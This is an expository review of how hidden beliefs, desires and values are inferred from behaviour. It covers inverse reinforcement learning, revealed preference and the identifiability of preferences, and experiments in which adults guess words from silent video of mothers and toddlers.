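# Inferring mental states and values from observed behaviour: evidence from word learning and inverse reinforcement learning

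## What is hidden when we watch someone act?

Inferring mental states from behaviour means working out what a person believes, wants or values from what they visibly do. Psychologists study the problem partly because children manage to learn words such as "think" and "want", whose meanings nobody can point at. Computer scientists study it because they want machines to learn what people care about by watching them, instead of having programmers specify it, an approach they call value learning.

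Ann leaves her office at noon and walks to a café, though she could have walked to a park. An observer might say that she is walking, that she wants coffee, or that she thinks the park is closed, and all three may be true. We can see only the walking. Her desire for coffee and her belief about the park are hidden states, which cause a person's behaviour but can't be seen.

John Locke observed in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), in the chapter *Of the Imperfection of Words*, that when someone commits murder with a gun, pulling the trigger may be the only visible action. The intention, which is part of what makes the act murder, has no necessary connection with that movement.

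An observer sees only behaviour and reasons backwards to the hidden state that caused it. But quite different hidden states can cause the same behaviour.

### Beliefs, desires and values

A belief is what Ann takes to be true, rightly or wrongly, such as that the park is closed. Models usually represent a belief as a probability, so she can be 90% sure of it. A desire is a wish for some outcome, such as having a coffee now. A value is what she cares about, and it can conflict with what she does from day to day. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour well and still be wrong about what they value.

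A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, such as the probability that Ann goes to the café at noon on a working day. A reward function assigns a number to each situation, action or outcome, and the modeller assumes the person tries to maximise the total over time. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods that infer a reward function from observed behaviour and use it to represent what a person values. Economists use utility functions in much the same way. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields started separately and converged on similar formulas.

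An observer with enough patience can learn Ann's lunchtime policy by counting her choices, but cannot learn her reward function that way.

### Reasoning backwards from a choice

To reason from behaviour to its cause, an observer first needs an account of how the cause produces the behaviour. People do not always take the option they like best, so most models use softmax choice, in which better options get chosen more often but not always. For Ann the rule is

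P(café) = exp(β × café) / [exp(β × café) + exp(β × park)]

where "café" and "park" stand for how much she likes each, in arbitrary units, and exp is the exponential function. The parameter β (beta) sets how reliably she follows her preferences. At β = 0 she might as well flip a coin, and as β grows she comes closer to always taking the better option. Suppose Ann prefers the café by 1 unit and β is 1. Then the rule sends her to the café 73% of the time and to the park 27% of the time.

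The other 27% can be interpreted in different ways. Economists, as Rawat and Rust explain, assume that Ann always does what is best for her on the day but knows things the observer doesn't (perhaps a friend is waiting in the park). Some work in IRL treats the same trips as errors. Both interpretations use the same softmax formula for the choice, so the trips alone cannot show which is right.

The second ingredient is Bayes' rule, which specifies how far an observer should change their mind when evidence comes in. The new odds between two rival hypotheses are the old odds multiplied by how many times more probable the evidence is under the first hypothesis than under the second.

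Suppose an observer starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that Ann prefers the café by 1 unit or that she prefers the park by 1 unit. The probability that she visits the café is 73% under the first hypothesis and 27% under the second, so each café visit multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by about 2.7. The probability of the first hypothesis rises from 50% to 73% after one visit, 88% after two and 95% after three.

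This apparently fast learning depends on the assumed value of β. If the observer thought Ann chose more haphazardly, with β at 0.2, the same three visits would raise the probability of the café hypothesis only to about 65%. The observer also can't infer β from the visits, because only the product of β and the preference enters the formula. A preference of 1 unit with β = 1 gives exactly the same percentages as a preference of 2 units with β = 0.5.

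### Two explanations that fit every visit

A third hypothesis is that Ann prefers the park by 1 unit but is sure it is closed. She is then choosing between the café and a lunch hour wasted on walking to a closed park. If she values the wasted hour 1 unit less than the café, under softmax she goes to the café 73% of the time, just as she would if she liked the café 1 unit better than the park.

The table gives the observer's probabilities after a run of café visits, starting from equal odds on all three hypotheses.

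| Café visits in a row | Prefers the café | Prefers the park | Prefers the park, believes it closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 42% | 16% | 42% |
| 3 | 49% | 2% | 49% |
| 10 | 50% | under 0.01% | 50% |

The hypothesis that Ann simply prefers the park quickly becomes improbable. The odds between the other two hypotheses, the café preference and the false belief, never change, because each visit is equally probable under both and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 1. If the observer started out thinking the café preference four times as likely as the false belief, it would still be four times as likely after a thousand visits. The two hypotheses are observationally equivalent, meaning that they give exactly the same predictions about what the observer will see, so no amount of those observations can tell them apart.

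If Ann is certain that the park is closed, how much she would enjoy it if it were open has no effect on her choice. She would spend her lunch hours the same way whether she liked it 1 unit more than the café or 100 units more. Evans and colleagues found the same problem in a computer model of a person choosing where to eat. The person takes a roundabout route to a vegetarian café, past a noodle shop that is closed. If the person thought the shop was open, the detour suggests a strong liking for noodles. If the person knew it was closed, we learn nothing from the detour about whether they like noodles.

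People see this ambiguity too. The researchers showed 40 people the detour and asked them to explain it in their own words. Some wrote that the walker had headed for the noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the café. Others thought the walker was avoiding the temptation of a nearby donut store. False beliefs and simple preferences were more common than temptation in both people's explanations and the model's.

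The two hypotheses about Ann predict the same behaviour only while nothing changes. As long as she keeps going to the café, she has no occasion to discover that she is wrong about the park. But if a colleague mentions that the park is open, an Ann who prefers the café carries on as before, while an Ann who prefers the park starts going there 73% of the time. Anyone who wants to know what Ann would do in new circumstances, or what would be good for her, needs to know which hypothesis is right, and the record of her lunches does not help us decide. Rawat and Rust make the general point that two reward functions that fit the same behaviour equally well can lead to different predictions once the environment changes.

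Economists have long struggled with this problem. Since Paul Samuelson's work in 1938, they have inferred people's preferences from their purchases. This method, called revealed preference, is reliable when people know what their choices will lead to, but usually they don't. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) uses the ultimatum game to show what then goes wrong. In this laboratory game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had taken this as a sign that people care about fairness.

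Manski imagines six types of proposer, each with one of two desires (maximise my own money, or care equally about both players' money) and one of three beliefs about which offers the other player will accept. For example, a selfish proposer dividing $10 might believe that the chance of acceptance rises in proportion to the offer, from 0% at $0 to 100% at $10. Offering $5 would then earn this player $2.50 on average, while offering $4 or $6 would earn $2.40, so the player offers half. Four of the six types offer half, two of them selfish and two fair-minded.

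The usual solution is to assume what a person believes and infer what they want. Economists commonly assume that people's expectations are correct, which in Ann's case would rule out the false belief and leave only the preference for the café. Manski considers this assumption generally implausible, since people forming expectations face the same shortage of data as the economists studying them. An observer can also assume the desire and infer the belief. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed servers want to win the game and could then infer what they believed about where to serve. In both cases, a mistake in the assumed state leads to a mistake in the inferred one.

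Manski proposes asking people for their expectations as probabilities, which for Ann would mean asking how likely she thinks it is that the park is open. That would settle her case as set up here, but not every case, because two of Manski's six proposers, one selfish and one fair-minded, hold identical beliefs and make the same offer.

IRL began with a similar problem in Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine is given a reward function and has to find good behaviour. Ng and Russell instead asked which reward function would explain behaviour already observed. They hoped to model how people and animals learn, and to give machines a reward function for tasks where nobody knows how to write one down, such as clearing a table. Even assuming the behaviour was optimal, they found that a large set of reward functions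 fits any given policy, a problem they called degeneracy. False beliefs like Ann's make the reward function even harder to infer.

### What a word means and what a person thinks

Learning what the English word "think" means is a different problem from working out whether Ann thinks the park is closed, although both concern something invisible. The word's meaning is shared by all speakers of English, so a learner can collect evidence for it from anyone who talks. The answer about Ann applies only to her and may change by tomorrow. Someone who knows the verb perfectly can still be wrong about Ann, and a child could suspect that Ann is mistaken about the park before having a word for it.

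The traditional account of how children learn words also comes from Locke. People show a child a thing, such as milk or a dog, and repeat its name. Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, agreed that learners have only publicly available cues, and asked how much learners can determine from them. He imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past, a local says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit there is also a rabbit stage, a brief slice of a rabbit's life, so a speaker would agree to "rabbit" in exactly the same situations as "rabbit stage".

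No child seems tempted by Quine's rabbit stages, but Gleitman (1990), in *The Structural Sources of Verb Meanings*, found the same difficulty in everyday verbs. She left aside where concepts come from and asked only how a child who already has ideas such as thinking or chasing finds out which sound goes with which idea, which is called the mapping problem. Whenever George pushes a truck, the truck moves, so a new verb used for the scene could mean "push" or "move". Other scenes may help with that pair, since trucks sometimes move with nobody pushing them. No scene helps with "chase" and "flee", because hounds are chasing a fox only if the fox is fleeing from them.

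"Chase" and "flee" fit all the same occasions, much as Ann's two hypotheses do. Gleitman was writing about verbs, not preferences, so the comparison is an inference, and a limited one. The verbs differ in the speaker's point of view, since "chase" describes what the hounds are doing and "flee" describes what the fox is doing. To learn such a word, a child needs some grasp of a particular person's state of mind, so what the word means and what that person has in mind are different questions that are hard to separate.

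Verbs like "think" are harder again, because they don't describe anything in the scene. Gleitman invites the reader to try learning "think" by sorting situations into those where someone is thinking and those where no one is, and then to distinguish it from "guess", "wonder", "know" and "hope" in the same way. She concluded that observation alone could never teach it. Locke had already made an exception to learning by observation for moral words, which he thought people mostly learn as sounds first, often without getting much beyond a loose idea of the meaning. Gleitman complained that hardly anyone had checked whether children learn other words by watching, because it seemed so obvious. Psychologists have since tested this by asking adults to guess missing words from silent video.

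## Which words can people guess from silent video?

Toddlers say "ball" and "doggie" long before they say "think", although their mothers often say "think" to them. Names of objects make up almost half of an English-speaking child's first words, and verbs are nearly absent. One-year-olds might have ideas such as thinking but be unable to work out which words refer to them, which is called the mapping problem. Many psychologists have instead concluded that children this young do not yet have these ideas, and so cannot learn the words for them.

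In *Human Simulations of Vocabulary Learning*, Gillette, Gleitman and colleagues (1998) simulated a child's word learning by asking adults to guess a mother's words from silent video. They filmed four mothers at home, for about an hour each, playing with their children of 18 to 24 months and a bag of new toys. They picked the 24 nouns and 24 verbs that the mothers had said most often, and for each word chose six occasions when a mother said it. Each clip ran from about 30 seconds before the word to about 10 seconds after it. They removed the sound and put in a beep at the moment the mother said the word. They left out scenes in which a viewer might have read her lips or in which she was talking about something off camera.

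The researchers showed these clips to 84 undergraduates, who each guessed 16 words, eight nouns and eight verbs. The students knew whether each word was a noun or a verb, and that all six beeps stood for the same word. They wrote down a guess after each beep and a final guess at the end. Only the mother's exact word counted as correct, though differences such as plural or past tense did not matter.

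Psychologists call this kind of experiment the human simulation paradigm. Adults guess a word that the experimenters have replaced with a beep or a nonsense form, using only the evidence the experimenters allow them. The name comes from computer simulations, in which researchers give a computer some of the data a child receives and see how closely its learning resembles the child's. In the human version, college students take the computer's place.

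On their final guesses the students got 45% of the nouns right and 15% of the verbs. Every noun was guessed by at least one student, but no student ever guessed these eight verbs: "know", "like", "love", "say", "think", "have", "make" and "pop". (The study's report later lists "see" in place of "have".) "Pop" is surprising because popping is easy to see, but four of the others name states of mind. Leaving out all eight raises the score for verbs only to 23%, about half the score for nouns, so they explain only part of the gap.

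The wrong answers also followed a pattern. The most common final answer was correct for 15 of the 24 nouns but only 6 of the 24 verbs. For the other 18 verbs, more students settled on a particular wrong word than on the right one.

The researchers divided the words at random into three lists, and one list showed no real gap between nouns and verbs. Its verbs were as hard as those on the other lists, but some of its nouns were unusually hard. Only one student guessed "Mommy", apparently because the rest did not think of names as possible answers. "Hat" was also hard. In four of its six scenes, a child was using a sun visor to carry a basketball. Each list had only eight nouns, so each noun counted for 12.5 percentage points of the average, and two or three hard ones could wipe out most of the nouns' advantage. These hard nouns also suggest that being a noun does not in itself make a word easy.

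Gillette and colleagues warn against using the 15% figure to predict children's learning, because children may hear a word 7 times or 800 times before they learn it. They do think we can interpret the difference between kinds of words.

### Words that bring a picture to mind

To find out what makes a word easy to guess, Gillette and colleagues ran a second experiment without videos. They asked 60 other students to rate the words from 1 (not at all imageable) to 7 (extremely imageable). A word is imageable if it quickly and easily brings to mind a picture, a sound or some other sensory experience. One group rated all 48 words mixed together, another only the nouns and a third only the verbs.

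In the mixed list, every noun except "thing" scored higher than every verb except "hammer", which some raters probably pictured as the tool. When separate groups rated the nouns and the verbs, the nouns still averaged higher, at 5.75 against 4.43.

The researchers then used each word's imageability and whether it was a noun or a verb to predict how many students had guessed it from the videos. Imageability predicted success well, and once it was included, knowing whether a word was a noun or a verb did not improve the prediction.

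A weakness of this analysis is that nearly all the nouns were more imageable than nearly all the verbs, so few words could help distinguish between the two explanations. Comparing verbs only with other verbs avoids the problem, and the students still did better with the more imageable ones (a correlation of 0.43). They often guessed "push" and "throw", but seldom "want". Among the nouns, the link was not statistically reliable.

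*The Successes and Failures of Word-to-World Mapping* (Snedeker, Gleitman and Brent, 1999) gives better evidence about nouns. The researchers showed the same clips to another 84 students. In this experiment, 79% guessed "plane" and nobody guessed "things". Students guessed the everyday names of objects more than four times as often as other nouns. They guessed verbs for mental states, perception and communication less than half as often as verbs for actions.

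The gap between nouns and verbs seems to come from which words mothers say to toddlers. They often say "think" and "know", but hardly ever "thought" or "knowledge". Gillette and colleagues presume that if mothers said those nouns as often, viewers would fail to guess them too. They conclude that people can learn by observation alone only the words for things they can observe, and admit that this is close to a tautology.

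What counts as observable is less obvious. An elephant's trunk is as easy to see as the elephant, and a passenger as easy to see as a man, but children find "elephant" and "man" easier to learn. Gleitman, Cassidy and colleagues (2005), in *Hard Words*, concede that "concreteness", the usual label for this quality, needs a much sharper definition. In the videos, the same object on the floor was an elephant, a puppet and a toy, so a viewer who saw it clearly still had to work out which of these the mother was calling it. Imageability ratings predict which words people will guess, but they don't explain how people guess them.

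### Why test adults?

If a toddler fails to learn "think", we can't tell whether the toddler lacks the idea of thinking or the evidence for what the word means. College students already have the idea and know the word, so when they fail to guess the word from the clips, the clips must have lacked something they needed.

One way to check this is to give the same kind of viewer different evidence. Snedeker and Gleitman (2004), in *Why It Is Hard to Label Our Concepts*, divided 84 students into seven groups and gave each group different information about the same 24 verbs. The group that had only the silent scenes correctly guessed 18% of the verbs. Another group, which also had the mothers' sentences with a nonsense word in place of the verb, guessed 78%. In an overview, *Easy Words*, Gleitman and Trueswell (2018) accordingly describe learning from scenes alone as a first stage, which gives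 children the words they need to start learning from sentences.

Gillette and colleagues show that a shortage of information is enough to produce a child's pattern of easy and hard words, even in people who already have the relevant concepts. Their argument doesn't show that toddlers have the concept of thinking, and they say that gaps in children's understanding could also play a part.

Adults are imperfect stand-ins for infants in other ways too. They know what people usually say to toddlers, and they are recovering a word they already use, while a child is learning a new one. Snedeker and colleagues reply that the experiment measures how much information the scenes contain about the words. They argue that adults are at least as similar to infants as the computers researchers use for the same purpose. They add that they did not study whether infants can extract this information.

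The reply is more convincing when students fail than when they succeed. If a student who knows all about thinking can't pick out "think", an infant with only the same scenes to go on is unlikely to do better. But a student's correct guess of "plane" doesn't show that an infant could guess it. Fitch, Arunachalam and Lieberman (2021) note in *Mapping Word to World in ASL* that preschoolers and schoolchildren who tried the task performed much as adults do. But those children were far older than the toddlers in the videos and could already talk.

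The students were also told whether to look for a noun or a verb, a hint that infants don't get. Snedeker and colleagues removed this hint, telling their students only that about half the words were nouns and half were verbs. Scores fell from 45% to 26% for nouns and from 15% to 12% for verbs. A good part of the original 30-point gap came from the hint, though viewers without it still guessed nouns correctly about twice as often as verbs.

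### Is the test too hard?

One complaint is that the scoring was too strict. A student who wrote "trunk" when the mother had said "elephant" got no credit, but had clearly understood something. Gillette and colleagues therefore tried a scoring method that they call extravagantly liberal. Three raters who knew the real word watched each video and gave credit for any final guess that showed the student had the right object or event in mind, such as "trunk" for "elephant" or "grab" for "give". The score for nouns rose from 45% to 52.5%, and the score for verbs from 15% to 26%. The rise was proportionally larger for verbs, but the gap between nouns and verbs only narrowed from 30 points to 26.5. For verbs, students still did not have the right event in mind in about three-quarters of cases.

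Schoener, Johnson and Suanda (2025), in *Learning Partial Word Meanings From Referentially Ambiguous Naming Events*, take this criticism further. Parents and researchers usually say that a child knows a word when the child has a rough idea of what it refers to, and they argue that viewers should be held to the same standard. They showed adults pages from children's picture books with the text removed, and gave them a made-up word such as "blicket" to stand for a word that had been on all the pages, such as "apple". The adults first tried to guess the English word, and most had great trouble. They then saw two new pages and chose the one more likely to have "blicket" in its text. Even those who had failed to guess the word tended to choose correctly, presumably because they had noticed that "blicket" went with kitchens, shops or food without working out that it meant "apple".

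The raters in the earlier experiment gave credit only for the right object or event, so they would have missed learning of this sort. A viewer who scored zero may still have learned something about the word. Such learning may help less with "think". Apples turn up in kitchens and orchards, but people think everywhere, so there may be no typical setting for a viewer to notice. This is a guess, since Schoener and colleagues discuss the idea with examples such as apples, not thoughts.

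The clips may also have been too short to show what was going on, and a related experiment gives this worry some support. Gillette and colleagues had two judges cut each scene down to the part that explained why the mother had used the verb. For "Show me your truck", they kept the moment when the child held up the truck. These clips lasted about 20 seconds on average. Viewers guessed only 7.7% of the verbs, about half the 15% they had guessed from the longer clips, even though the cuts removed much irrelevant material. The researchers concluded that viewers do better when they can follow the gist of the conversation, and that 15% is the fairer estimate.

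The two experiments are hard to compare directly because the shorter clips were also grainy and in black and white, and a third of the verbs were different. Still, people might guess verbs better from ten-minute clips than from one-minute clips. Mental verbs showed no improvement over the lengths tested, since nobody guessed "think", "know" or "like" in either experiment.

A toddler with a toy held close to the face also sees a different scene from the one a camera records across the room. *Grounding Action Verbs in Egocentric Visual Perception* (Zhang, Cain and colleagues, 2022) used recordings from head cameras worn by children of about one to two years while they played with a parent. In the study, 278 adults recruited online guessed verbs from five-second clips, each with a beep three seconds in. The verbs all named actions that a viewer could see, which excluded even "look" and "see".

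The viewers were right 11% of the time. They did better with verbs for specific actions, such as "shake" and "cut" (16%), than with verbs that fit many different events, such as "go" and "make" (4.3%). People watching the same clip typically guessed four different verbs between them, and most of the wrong guesses made sense. In one clip, a child was shaking a toy helmet with one hand and throwing a block with the other. The parent had said "throw", but a viewer might well guess "shake". In another, a child was turning a Rubik's cube, which fits "twist" as well as "turn".

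Because these clips were so short, we can't tell from this experiment how much the child's point of view helps by itself. It may help somewhat, since Schoener and colleagues describe earlier work in which seeing several ambiguous clips of a word helped viewers only when the clips were filmed from the child's viewpoint. But that viewpoint clearly doesn't make verbs easy to guess, even when they describe things happening in front of the camera.

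### Signs instead of speech

Most of these experiments used English, and the advantage of nouns depends on the language. Fitch and colleagues made a version in American Sign Language (ASL), using videos of seven deaf children playing with their deaf mothers. They couldn't hide the signs without also hiding the mothers' faces and hands, so they left the signs visible and recruited hearing adults who knew no sign language. They ran two studies with 33 viewers each. Each viewer saw one 40-second clip for each of 48 common signs, and a beep marked the sign to guess. Viewers knew whether the sign was a noun or a verb in only one of the studies.

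| Language | Hint about word class | Nouns | Verbs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | No | 26% | 12% | Snedeker and colleagues |
| English | Yes | 45% | 15% | Gillette and colleagues |
| ASL | No | 10% | 20% | Fitch and colleagues |
| ASL | Yes | 25% | 28% | Fitch and colleagues |

Without the hint, viewers guessed verbs in ASL better than nouns. Much of this difference came from a bias toward answering with verbs. Viewers guessed a verb 64% of the time and a noun 18% of the time, perhaps because hearing people expect hand movements to stand for actions. With the hint, the two scores were about equal (the 3-point difference could be due to chance). Fitch and colleagues report that researchers using Mandarin also found no advantage for nouns.

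Many signs look like what they mean, such as a sign for "drink" that resembles lifting a glass to the mouth, and viewers guessed these more often. Resemblance sometimes misled them too. One viewer thought a mother signing "draw" was making an X on her hand and guessed "stop". Ratings of how concrete the words were did not predict success in the ASL experiment, whereas imageability ratings did in the English one. This may be because ASL viewers could get clues from the shape of a sign, while English viewers heard only a beep.

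Viewers also guessed verbs more accurately when the event happened during the clip, and more accurately still when the child performed it. Having the object in view made no reliable difference for nouns, perhaps because a room full of toys offers many other objects to choose from.

So nouns are easier than verbs partly because of English and the hints viewers get, but the low scores are more general. Even with the hint, nobody guessed the sign correctly in 44% of the ASL clips.

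### Seeing a thought and guessing "think"

Nobody guessed "think" from the English videos, but this doesn't show that people can't see thinking. The researchers asked viewers which word the mother had said, not what anyone in the video was thinking, and a viewer could know a good deal about her mind without being able to guess the word.

Snedeker and Gleitman give the example of a book passing from Alice to John. Alice is giving the book, handing it over and perhaps showing it to him. John is getting, receiving and taking it. Both are looking at it, and one of them, or the person describing the scene, is probably thinking about why Alice gave it to him. A viewer may notice all of this and still not know which part the speaker chose to mention.

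A viewer can correctly see that a child in a silent video is thinking and still be no closer to guessing the mother's word. Suppose, with invented figures, that the child looks thoughtful in 30% of the scenes in which the mother says "think" and in 30% of the scenes in which she says "put". The look is equally probable whichever word she says, so by Bayes' rule it leaves the odds between the two words unchanged. Signs of thought would help only if they were more common when people say "think" than when they say other things, but people think more or less all the time.

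The viewers could work out what someone wanted. The psychologist Steven Pinker had objected that these experiments neglect social cues between mother and child, such as where they look and point. Snedeker and Gleitman respond with the example of the verb "come". In all six of its clips, the mother was asking the child to come back to her, but the child kept running away. A viewer who only matched words to movements would have guessed "run" or "go". Yet 75% of the students guessed "come", both in Snedeker and Gleitman's experiment and in the original one.

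Here, viewers correctly guessed "come", a word for an action, by recognising what the mother wanted. Her wish was a good clue because a mother who wants her child back is likely to say "come". It would have been a poorer clue to "want", since mothers want things in most of the other scenes too.

Evans and colleagues, by contrast, asked people to explain why the walker took a detour past the noodle shop, which is a question about the walker's mind. To measure how accurately people read thoughts from behaviour, researchers have to ask that kind of question and compare the answers with what the person really believed or wanted. The zero for "think" in the word-guessing experiments doesn't measure that accuracy.

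## Does watching more examples help?

The students who watched silent videos saw six examples of each word. Snedeker (2000) points out in *Cross-Situational Observation and the Semantic Bootstrapping Hypothesis* that children may hear a common word thousands of times before they use it. So perhaps the students failed on verbs only because they saw too few examples.

Psychologists call learning a word by comparing all those examples cross-situational learning. A child hears "ball" and notices a ball, a spoon and a dog. The next time, there is a ball, a spoon and a hat, and the time after that, a ball and a shoe. Only the ball was there every time, so "ball" probably means the ball. Snedeker observes that everyone who has thought hard about how children learn their first words has come up with much the same idea.

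More examples should correct mistakes, because a coincidence is unlikely to keep repeating. Suppose a spoon is in view half the time. It has a 50% chance of being there the first time the mother says "ball", but only a 1 in 64 chance of being there all of the first six times, and a 1 in 4,096 chance of being there all of the first twelve.

This works perfectly only if the ball is there whenever the mother says "ball" and nothing else always is, and neither is true at home. Mothers ask where the ball has gone, and a learner who crossed out every absent object would then cross out the ball. A more forgiving learner favours whatever turns up most often with the word. This learner needs what Gillette and colleagues call "tiger constancy". There needn't be a tiger every time someone says "tiger", but over many occasions tigers have to stand out more than anything else.

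### What happened over six examples

The students wrote down a guess after every beep, and their guesses improved. When the word was "nose", 9 of the 28 students who saw its clips first guessed "elephant", but by the end 19 had settled on "nose". The most popular guess was right for 9 of the 24 nouns after one beep and for 15 at the end.

For verbs, it was right for 4 of the 24 at the start and only 6 at the end. Gillette and colleagues noticed that many of the wrong guesses would fit almost any scene. "Look" made up 14.8% of the wrong final guesses for verbs, and "play" made up 11.5%. "Toy" made up 10.6% of the wrong guesses for nouns. Students guessed "look" and "toy" more often as they saw more examples, and the increase was faster for "look".

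Looking for what all the scenes share tends to have this effect. Suppose a mother says "push" while her child is pushing a truck, then while pointing at a button the child hasn't pressed yet, then while warning the child not to push a lamp. Pushing is visible only in the first scene, but somebody is looking at something in all three. Each new scene may lack pushing but will almost always include looking, so the learner may come to favour "look" as the meaning of "push".

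A more careful learner would also check the scenes where the mother said something else. People look at things in those scenes too, so the meaning "look" doesn't help explain why she used this word. The students apparently didn't make enough use of this comparison.

The six beeps for a word also sometimes came from fewer than six scenes, because each time the mother repeated the word within a clip counted as a separate example. The average word had only 3.4 clips, so the students had, on average, fewer than six independent chances to correct themselves.

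### Would 85 examples be enough?

Snedeker estimated what would happen with more examples, using data from students who had not been told whether each word was a noun or a verb. Their scores rose with each example for both kinds of word. If every further example had helped as much, they would have reached 100% on both by the 85th.

Snedeker considers this forecast highly implausible. The more someone already knows about a word, the more likely it is that a new scene will only repeat what they know, so progress should slow. The bigger problem is that wrong answers were becoming more popular too. For each word, Snedeker compared the right answer with the most popular wrong one. For nouns, the right answer led from the first guess to the last. For verbs, the wrong answer started ahead and its lead grew. If that continued, more examples would make people surer of the wrong verb.

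One weakness of this comparison is that Snedeker picked each wrong answer because it was popular at the end, so it was bound to look strong there. But Snedeker picked the rivals for nouns in the same way, and the right nouns still beat them, so the selection method can't explain the difference between nouns and verbs. We don't know whether the trend would continue, since six examples are too few to reliably predict what happens after hundreds.

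Snedeker checked whether students were learning something about the verbs even when they guessed wrong, and found almost no sign of it. Students who missed a word were no more likely to answer with a noun when it was a noun than when it was a verb. When they missed a verb, 4.7% of their wrong answers came from the same broad family of verbs as the right one, compared with 3.6% when the right verb was unrelated. That difference could easily be due to chance. This test is cruder than the one Schoener and colleagues used with "apple", in which people who couldn't name the word still knew what kind of page it belonged on.

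Examples of other words might help indirectly, by teaching a learner what sort of meaning to expect. In this experiment, 37% of the students' noun guesses were right, compared with 10% of their verb guesses. Snedeker and colleagues suggest that children could notice this pattern and start to favour meanings that nouns usually have, such as objects and people. That would help them learn nouns faster but leave verbs further behind. It is also unclear how easily learners form such expectations from examples. The computer model in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) could memorise individual examples but did not form general expectations about new words, at least with the training it received.

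### Clear scenes are rare

Playing with a bag of new toys is a good occasion for naming things. In *How words can and cannot be learned by observation*, Medina, Snedeker and colleagues (2011) used recordings of more ordinary life, including meals and baths, with children aged 12 to 15 months. They cut 288 clips of 40 seconds, six for each of 24 nouns and 24 verbs, and showed them to 37 adults. The clips came in random order with the same beep for every word, so viewers could not compare examples of the same word, and nobody told them whether a word was a noun or a verb.

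Gleitman and Trueswell report that viewers correctly guessed 17% of the nouns and 6% of the verbs. In 90% of the clips, fewer than a third of viewers got the word. At least half got it in only 7% of the clips, all of which were for nouns, such as "bag", "ball" or "horse". When the researchers gave a shorter version of the task to 12 children aged three to five, the children were right 53% of the time on the clips that adults found clear and 22% of the time on the rest.

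More examples help with nouns partly because they make a child more likely to see a clear one. About 14% of the noun clips were clear. If that rate held for every noun and each example were independent, a child would have a 60% chance of seeing at least one clear example in six, and a 95% chance in 20.

Verbs had no clear examples in 144 clips, but this doesn't show that clear examples never occur. If one verb scene in a hundred were clear, a set of 144 would contain no clear scenes about a quarter of the time, and a child who heard the verb a thousand times would still see about ten clear scenes.

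*Perceiving referential intent* (Trueswell, Lin and colleagues, 2016) examined what makes a scene clear, using 351 clips of parents in 56 families saying everyday nouns such as "shoe" and "cookie" to children of 14 to 18 months. About 15 adults tried to guess the word in each clip. They were right 18% of the time, and 50 of the clips were clear by the same standard, with half the viewers guessing the word. Two coders then went through the clips second by second, noting whether the object was in view and who was attending to it.

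The object was in view at some point in 69% of even the least clear clips, so having it in view was not enough to make a clip clear. In the clear clips, it tended to appear suddenly just before the parent named it, and parent and child tended to turn their attention to it in the last three seconds or so before the word. Children attended to the object at some point in 82% of the clear clips and 23% of the least clear ones. These shifts of attention mattered even when the object had been in view nearly all along.

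To test whether the timing itself helped, Trueswell and colleagues took 27 clear clips and moved the beep. Viewers saw the same events but thought the parent had spoken earlier or later. Moving the beep by one second didn't reduce the number of right guesses, though it made viewers less confident. Playing it two seconds too early did reduce right guesses, and so did moving it four seconds in either direction. Viewers were evidently using what happened around the time the parent said the word, as well as the general situation.

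Viewers were also more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, although nobody told them which guesses were right. A learner with the same sense of confidence could learn from the clear scenes and ignore most of the others.

Families differ a lot in how often they provide clear scenes. Gleitman and Trueswell describe a study by Erica Cartmill and colleagues in which viewers guessed 45% of the words from the clearest family and 5% from the least clear. Children from clearer families had larger vocabularies three years later, even after the researchers controlled for how much their parents talked. The amount of talk also mattered. Something else about these families could explain the correlation, but it fits the idea that children learn more from a few clear examples than from many vague ones.

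All of this concerns words for objects. Parent and child can both turn to look at a shoe just before one of them says "shoe", but when someone says "think", there is usually nothing to look at. The same cues may therefore be of little use for learning mental verbs, though the timing study didn't test this because its clips contained only concrete nouns.

### One guess or many?

Psychologists disagree about whether learners keep statistics on many possible meanings from one example to the next or remember only their latest guess.

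The case for statistical learning comes largely from Yu and Smith (2007), in *Rapid Word Learning Under Uncertainty via Cross-Situational Statistics*. They played made-up words to 38 students while showing them pictures of unusual objects. In the hardest version, each trial had four words and four pictures, and nothing indicated which went with which. Each of the 18 words came up six times, and the training took less than six minutes. The students then heard each word and picked one of four pictures. They averaged almost 10 correct out of 18, compared with 4.5 expected from guessing. They got more than 13 when each trial had three words and three pictures, and more than 16 when it had two of each. Many had been sure they had learned nothing. Smith and Yu (2007), in *Infants rapidly learn word-referent mappings via cross-situational statistics*, found that infants of 12 and 14 months also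 learn words over a series of ambiguous trials.

The task in these experiments was much less ambiguous than learning words in everyday life. The correct picture appeared every time the word did, while wrong pictures that appeared with the word at least once did so, on average, less than a quarter of the time.

Medina and colleagues tested the idea by showing 64 adults five clips of real scenes for each of eight common nouns, mixed in with clips for other words. They used a made-up word for each noun so that viewers could connect its examples. Most viewers got one clear clip and four unclear ones for each noun. The order of the clips greatly affected viewers' answers, whereas someone who kept statistics on everything should reach the same answer in any order, since the total evidence is the same.

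| When the clear clip came | Right on that clip | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| First | 66% | 37% |
| Third | 39% | 9% |
| Fifth | 22% | 10% |
| Third, after a break of 1–3 days | 45% | 17% |
| Fifth, after a break of 1–3 days | 47% | 18% |

People who had already guessed wrong from an unclear clip learned less from the clear one. The last two rows come from a later experiment with 35 people, in which viewers took a break before the clear clip. The break more than doubled their success when the clear clip came fifth, perhaps because they had forgotten their earlier mistakes. The other gains from the break were too small to be statistically reliable. A group that saw only unclear clips did not improve.

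In *Propose but verify*, Trueswell, Medina and colleagues (2013) explain these results with a simpler learner, which guesses one meaning for a word and checks it the next time it hears the word. If the guess fits the new scene, the learner keeps it. Otherwise, it guesses again, with no memory of the alternatives.

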